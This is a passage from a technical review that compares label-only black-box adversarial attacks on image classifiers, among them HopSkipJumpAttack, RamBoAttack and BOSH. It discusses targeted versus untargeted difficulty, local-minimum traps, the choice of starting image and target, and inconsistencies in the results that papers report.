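A targeted attack also starts farther away. In other experiments on ImageNet networks, the line to random noise crossed the boundary at a distance of about 50, and the line to a random target image at about 85. The targeted starting distance was thus only 1.7 times the untargeted one, whereas after 1,000 queries HopSkipJumpAttack's targeted distance was 7.4 times its untargeted distance. Relative to a typical start, the untargeted attack had by then reduced its distance by roughly 80%, and the targeted attack by only about 15%.

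HopSkipJumpAttack scales its steps and its random test changes in proportion to the current distance. If the boundary of the target class were just a magnified copy of the untargeted boundary, the attack would therefore need about as many queries to halve the distance in both cases. The targeted attack's slower progress suggests that the boundaries differ in shape as well as distance.

A closer start still saves queries, as the copy-and-paste method showed, because the attack can skip the early part of the search.

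### Curvature and distance

CGBA-H's advantage in targeted attacks fits the idea that the boundary of a target class is more curved, though distance from the original image may explain part of the difference. Brendel and colleagues note that the boundary typically gets flatter as an attack approaches that image.

*BlackboxBench* provides indirect evidence on both distance and curvature. Zheng and colleagues found that various query-based attacks needed more queries for images far from the decision boundary. An attacker aiming for a distant target class is in a similar position, so this supports distance as a cause. Their finding on boundary shape gives less support to the curvature explanation. Networks with smoother boundaries, such as the vision transformer ViT-B/16, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, whose boundaries were more fragmented. This compares different networks,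 so it doesn't settle whether curvature makes one goal harder than the other on the same network, though it does show that a smoother boundary isn't always easier to attack.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries an attack needs also depends on how many pixel values the image has and how smooth the boundary is. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR picture, which makes a gradient direction harder to estimate for both targeted and untargeted attacks. A targeted attack has farther to go, so slow progress leaves it with more distance still to cover.

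### Getting stuck

Part of the gap may also come from the bad local minima that Chen and colleagues warned about. These are points on the boundary from which every small step along it leads farther from the original, although a closer point exists elsewhere.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, illustrate the problem with a model that has only two inputs and the boundary

z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³

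The target class lies above this curve, which dips twice between z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 2, with a peak between the dips. In 100,000 runs each from one fixed starting point, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the nearest point of the target class, and HopSkipJumpAttack found it 2.5% of the time. All three attacks could find it from other starting points.

To see how often this happens on real images, Vo and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images towards each of the nine other classes, with 50,000 queries per attack. They called a pair of original and target images hard if the attack couldn't get below a chosen distance, usually 0.9. This threshold is strict, since 0.9 is a typical change of only about 4 grey levels per value, but it is more than three times the median distance they measured for HopSkipJumpAttack with the same number of queries.

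Hard cases were concentrated in particular pairs of classes. For example, a car was hard to turn into a "dog" but not into a "bird", and even 100,000 queries didn't bring the "dog" image closer. On ImageNet, a white stork was hard to turn into a "goldfish" but not into a "digital watch".

RamBoAttack is designed to escape such traps. It runs HopSkipJumpAttack or Sign-OPT until progress stalls, and then switches to a method called BlockDescent:

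1. BlockDescent picks one or more small squares at random, each in a single colour channel.
2. It moves every value in those squares by a fixed amount towards its value in the original.
3. If the whole image is now closer to the original, it queries the model, and keeps the change only if the label is still right.
4. After it has covered the whole image, it reduces the amount and starts again.

BlockDescent does not estimate gradients, so it can still make progress where gradient estimates have become unreliable. When BlockDescent also stalls, Sign-OPT refines the result.

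The next table compares targeted attacks after 50,000 queries. Vo and colleagues used 900 pairs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. The version of RamBoAttack shown begins with HopSkipJumpAttack.

| Images | Attack | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 0.319 | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.273 | 0.460 | 0.683 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sign-OPT | 0.267 | 0.420 | 0.562 |
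| CIFAR-10 | RamBoAttack | 0.260 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 20.71 | 23.73 | 15.65 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJumpAttack | 4.87 | 7.09 | 5.11 |
| ImageNet | Sign-OPT | 5.87 | 7.79 | 7.84 |
| ImageNet | RamBoAttack | 3.92 | 4.80 | 3.70 |

On CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack's mean is 35% lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's, but its median is only 5% lower. Traps therefore seriously harm a minority of attacks and hardly affect the typical one. The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks also appears in the medians, so traps can explain little of it on CIFAR-10. They may explain more on ImageNet, where the median is 20% lower, though part of that reduction could come from RamBoAttack searching better even where there are no traps.

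The untargeted tests suggest that traps are mainly a problem for targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack did about as well as HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT, with about 97% of its results within a distance of 0.5 after 25,000 queries. On ImageNet, it beat HopSkipJumpAttack but not Sign-OPT.

On CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack reduced the standard deviation by almost three quarters. A better search would have left most of that spread in place if some targets were simply much farther away than others, so most of the apparent difference between easy and hard targets came from the search. On ImageNet, the standard deviation fell by only about a quarter, so more of the spread may reflect real differences in distance.

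### One target class, ten target images

A pair may be hard because of its target class or the particular target image. To test the effect of the image, Vo and colleagues took 100 hard pairs for the Boundary Attack and another 100 for HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT. They kept the original images and target classes but replaced each target image with ten randomly chosen images from the same class, and gave each attack 50,000 queries.

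The three older attacks reached distances that varied widely between the ten images, while RamBoAttack's varied much less. On 100 pairs that weren't hard, all the attacks did about equally well. The target image therefore matters most for pairs on which the attack is likely to get stuck.

No target image was best for every attack. In one example, with a car as the original image and "dog" as the target class, the Boundary Attack did better starting from one photograph of a dog, while HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT did better starting from another.

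This experiment probably overstates the effect of the target image on a typical attack. The researchers selected the pairs because an attack had already failed on them, so a new image was likely to do better even if it had no special advantage. The attacks are also random, so two runs from the same image can end at different distances. Separating the image's effect from chance would require several runs from each image.

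### How stable are attacks to their starting point?

Brendel and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack as very stable to the choice of starting point, but Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, conclude that label-only attacks are much more sensitive to the starting point than white-box attacks are. The numbers behind these statements conflict less than the wording suggests.

Brendel and colleagues' evidence is a set of ten untargeted runs on one image, which ended at two different solutions. The solutions' L2 distances from the original image differed by a factor of about 1.5, but both changes were far below one grey level per value, so the difference would not matter to an attacker.

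Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT from about 400 random starting points on one MNIST image. The final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, a factor of only 1.14. Carlini and Wagner's attack ended between 1.41 and 1.47, so the label-only attack had the wider spread but also reached the smallest distance. The starting point mattered far more on a model made of decision trees, where Sign-OPT's final distances ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

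The image that Brendel and colleagues used to show stability had a wider relative spread than the neural-network example that Xiao and colleagues used to show sensitivity, but one image from each paper is too little to settle the question. Both tests were also untargeted and used random starting points, so they provide no direct evidence about target images.

### Running several attacks at once

The simplest remedy for a bad starting point is to run the attack from many points and keep the best result. BOSH does this with fewer queries. It starts with a pool of directions and runs an existing attack on each for a while. It then drops the directions with the largest distances, replaces them with new ones that resemble the best fifth of the directions tried so far, and continues the attack on the new pool.

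Xiao and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST images, using Sign-OPT as the existing attack. "Halving" means dropping the worst directions without adding new ones.

| Method | Starting directions | Average L2 distance | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Sign-OPT, best result | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Sign-OPT, best result | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |
| Halving | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 |
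| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 829,865 |

With 30 directions, BOSH reached the same average distance as 100 complete attacks, using a tenth of the queries. But it used ten times as many queries as a single attack and reduced the distance by 15%. On ImageNet, 30 directions reduced the average distance from 1.43 to 1.18, with up to 200,000 queries allowed per direction. This many queries is more realistic for a researcher testing a model than for someone attacking a commercial service.

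The halving result is useful for targeted attacks too. Dropping the worst directions along the way cut the number of queries by almost 80% and barely increased the distance, which shows that early progress predicts the final result fairly well. An attacker with several target images could start an attack from each and drop the attacks that make little progress.

The other half of BOSH is harder to transfer to targeted attacks, because a new direction may never reach the target class. Xiao and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so it is unclear how many queries these failures would use.

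### Choosing the target class

Some classes are nearer to the original than others, so the rule for choosing target classes affects how hard the targeted goal appears. Chen and colleagues choose at random from all the wrong labels. Brendel and colleagues do the same on ImageNet, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they use the next label in the list, wrapping from the last label to the first. In the four-class example, the target for the original in class A is 2.67 away on average if chosen at random, but 1 away if it is the next label, B.

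The next-label rule is easy to reproduce but covers only 10 of the 90 possible pairs of original and target classes in CIFAR-10. In the usual label order, "bird" comes directly after "automobile", so the rule includes the car-to-bird pair that Vo and colleagues found easy but not the car-to-dog pair they found hard.

Vo and colleagues therefore recommend test sets in which every original class has the same number of images and the same number of target classes. Their CIFAR-10 set has ten images per class and uses all nine possible target classes for each image. Covering every pair of classes is impractical on ImageNet, so they take one image from each of 200 classes and choose five target classes at random for each image.

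Another rule is to target the least likely class, the one the model scores lowest for the original image. In the four-class example this is D, at distance 5. This rule tests something close to the worst case, although the lowest-scoring class isn't always the farthest away. A researcher who can see the model's scores can apply it, but a label-only attacker can't.

The best rule for choosing a target label depends on the attacker's purpose. A random target gives a reasonable idea of the average difficulty for an attacker who needs one particular label, however far away it is. It overstates the difficulty for an attacker who would accept any of several labels, because that attacker can aim for the easiest.

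### Choosing the target image

Once the class is fixed, researchers also choose target images in different ways, and the choice may use queries.

| Work | Target image | Queries used for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | one random image of the class | none |
| Swaminathan and Akgün | one random image, correctly classified | none during the attack |
| Brunner and colleagues | closest image in ImageNet's validation set | none to compare distances |
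| Reza, Rahmati and colleagues | best of fifty, in a separate test | about 110, included in the comparison |
| Vo and colleagues | best of a pool, in their general protocol | not specified |

The attacker can pick the closest image without querying the model, since this only requires computing distances. But it requires a large collection of images of the target class, and the closest image isn't always the best. In the four-class example, a target image at (6, 8) leads to a distance of 5 after the first binary search. Another image at (9, 4.1) is slightly closer to the original, at 9.89 instead of 10, but the line from it to the original leaves region D at a distance of 9.65.

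Comparing where the lines cross the boundary takes a few queries but uses information about the model. The test with fifty target images shows that choosing the image with the nearest crossing speeds up an attack. It doesn't show that this image also leads to the smallest final distance, and Vo and colleagues say no known method can identify a good starting image in advance. The two findings are compatible because a closer first crossing saves queries even if the attack later gets stuck.

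*GuidedRay* found that more target images also help an attack that may fail to find a first direction. A fair comparison has to give every attack the same number of target images and count the queries used to choose between them. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from choosing a better image can be wrongly credited to the algorithm.

### Measures of success

Two attacks can rank differently by median and by mean. On CIFAR-10 after 50,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had a smaller median than the Boundary Attack (0.273 against 0.319) but a larger mean (0.460 against 0.399). The median describes the typical attack but doesn't reflect how badly the worst ones fail, while a few such failures can dominate the mean. Vo and colleagues report both for this reason.

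A success rate at a fixed distance threshold is closer to what an attacker wants to know, provided people would overlook a change of that size. Chen and colleagues plot success rates against many thresholds, so readers can apply their own.

Swaminathan and Akgün use a relative threshold, a percentage cut in the distance between the original and the target image, so visible changes can count as successes. If the images start at a distance of 90, a 75% cut, which they use in one of their charts, leaves a difference of about 15 grey levels per value. Reducing that to 3 grey levels would take a cut of about 95%.

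A relative measure is also unsuitable for comparing the two goals, because the attacks start at different distances. A 90% cut leaves a distance of 5 for an untargeted attack that starts at 50, but 8.5 for a targeted attack that starts at 85. The two attacks would count as equally successful even though the targeted one makes a 70% larger change.

Swaminathan and Akgün also report the area under the curve of distance against queries, which is smaller when an attack reduces the distance early. On ResNet-50, the areas up to about 602 queries were 53,575 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 35,133 for TEA. Dividing by the number of queries gives average distances of roughly 89 and 58, both far too large for an imperceptible change.

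### Four sets of results for HopSkipJumpAttack

Two papers can report very different results for the same attack even when they use the same measure. The table shows median L2 distances for targeted HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images.

| Reported by | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 | – | – |
| Reza, Rahmati and colleagues | 64.3 | 34.6 | 8.0 | – | – |
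| Vo and colleagues | – | – | – | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Swaminathan and Akgün | 86.8 | 83.3 | 79.6 | – | – |

The first three sets agree reasonably well. The success rates next to Vo and colleagues' medians for HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT at 25,000 queries don't fit any single threshold, so the two medians may have been swapped. If so, HopSkipJumpAttack's median would be 9.8, which is also close to the other results.

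Swaminathan and Akgün's result after 20,000 queries is seven times as large as that of Chen and colleagues, who designed the attack. Different images can't easily explain this, since the other three groups also used different sets. On another network, VGG16, the median was the same, 85.219, after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 queries, which suggests that many of the runs had stopped making progress.

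The paper doesn't explain the stall. One possible cause is rounding, which can erase the tiny changes that HopSkipJumpAttack uses to estimate directions. This is only a guess, and checking it would require rerunning the code.

The discrepancy greatly exaggerates TEA's advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack. After 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, TEA followed by CGBA-H reached a median distance of 4.0 from the original image. Swaminathan and Akgün's own figure for HopSkipJumpAttack is about 20 times as large, but Chen and colleagues' figure is only 2.7 times as large. After 1,000 queries, TEA's distance of 41.1 is still well below the 64.3 and 72.0 that the other groups measured for HopSkipJumpAttack, so its early lead doesn't depend on the faulty baseline.
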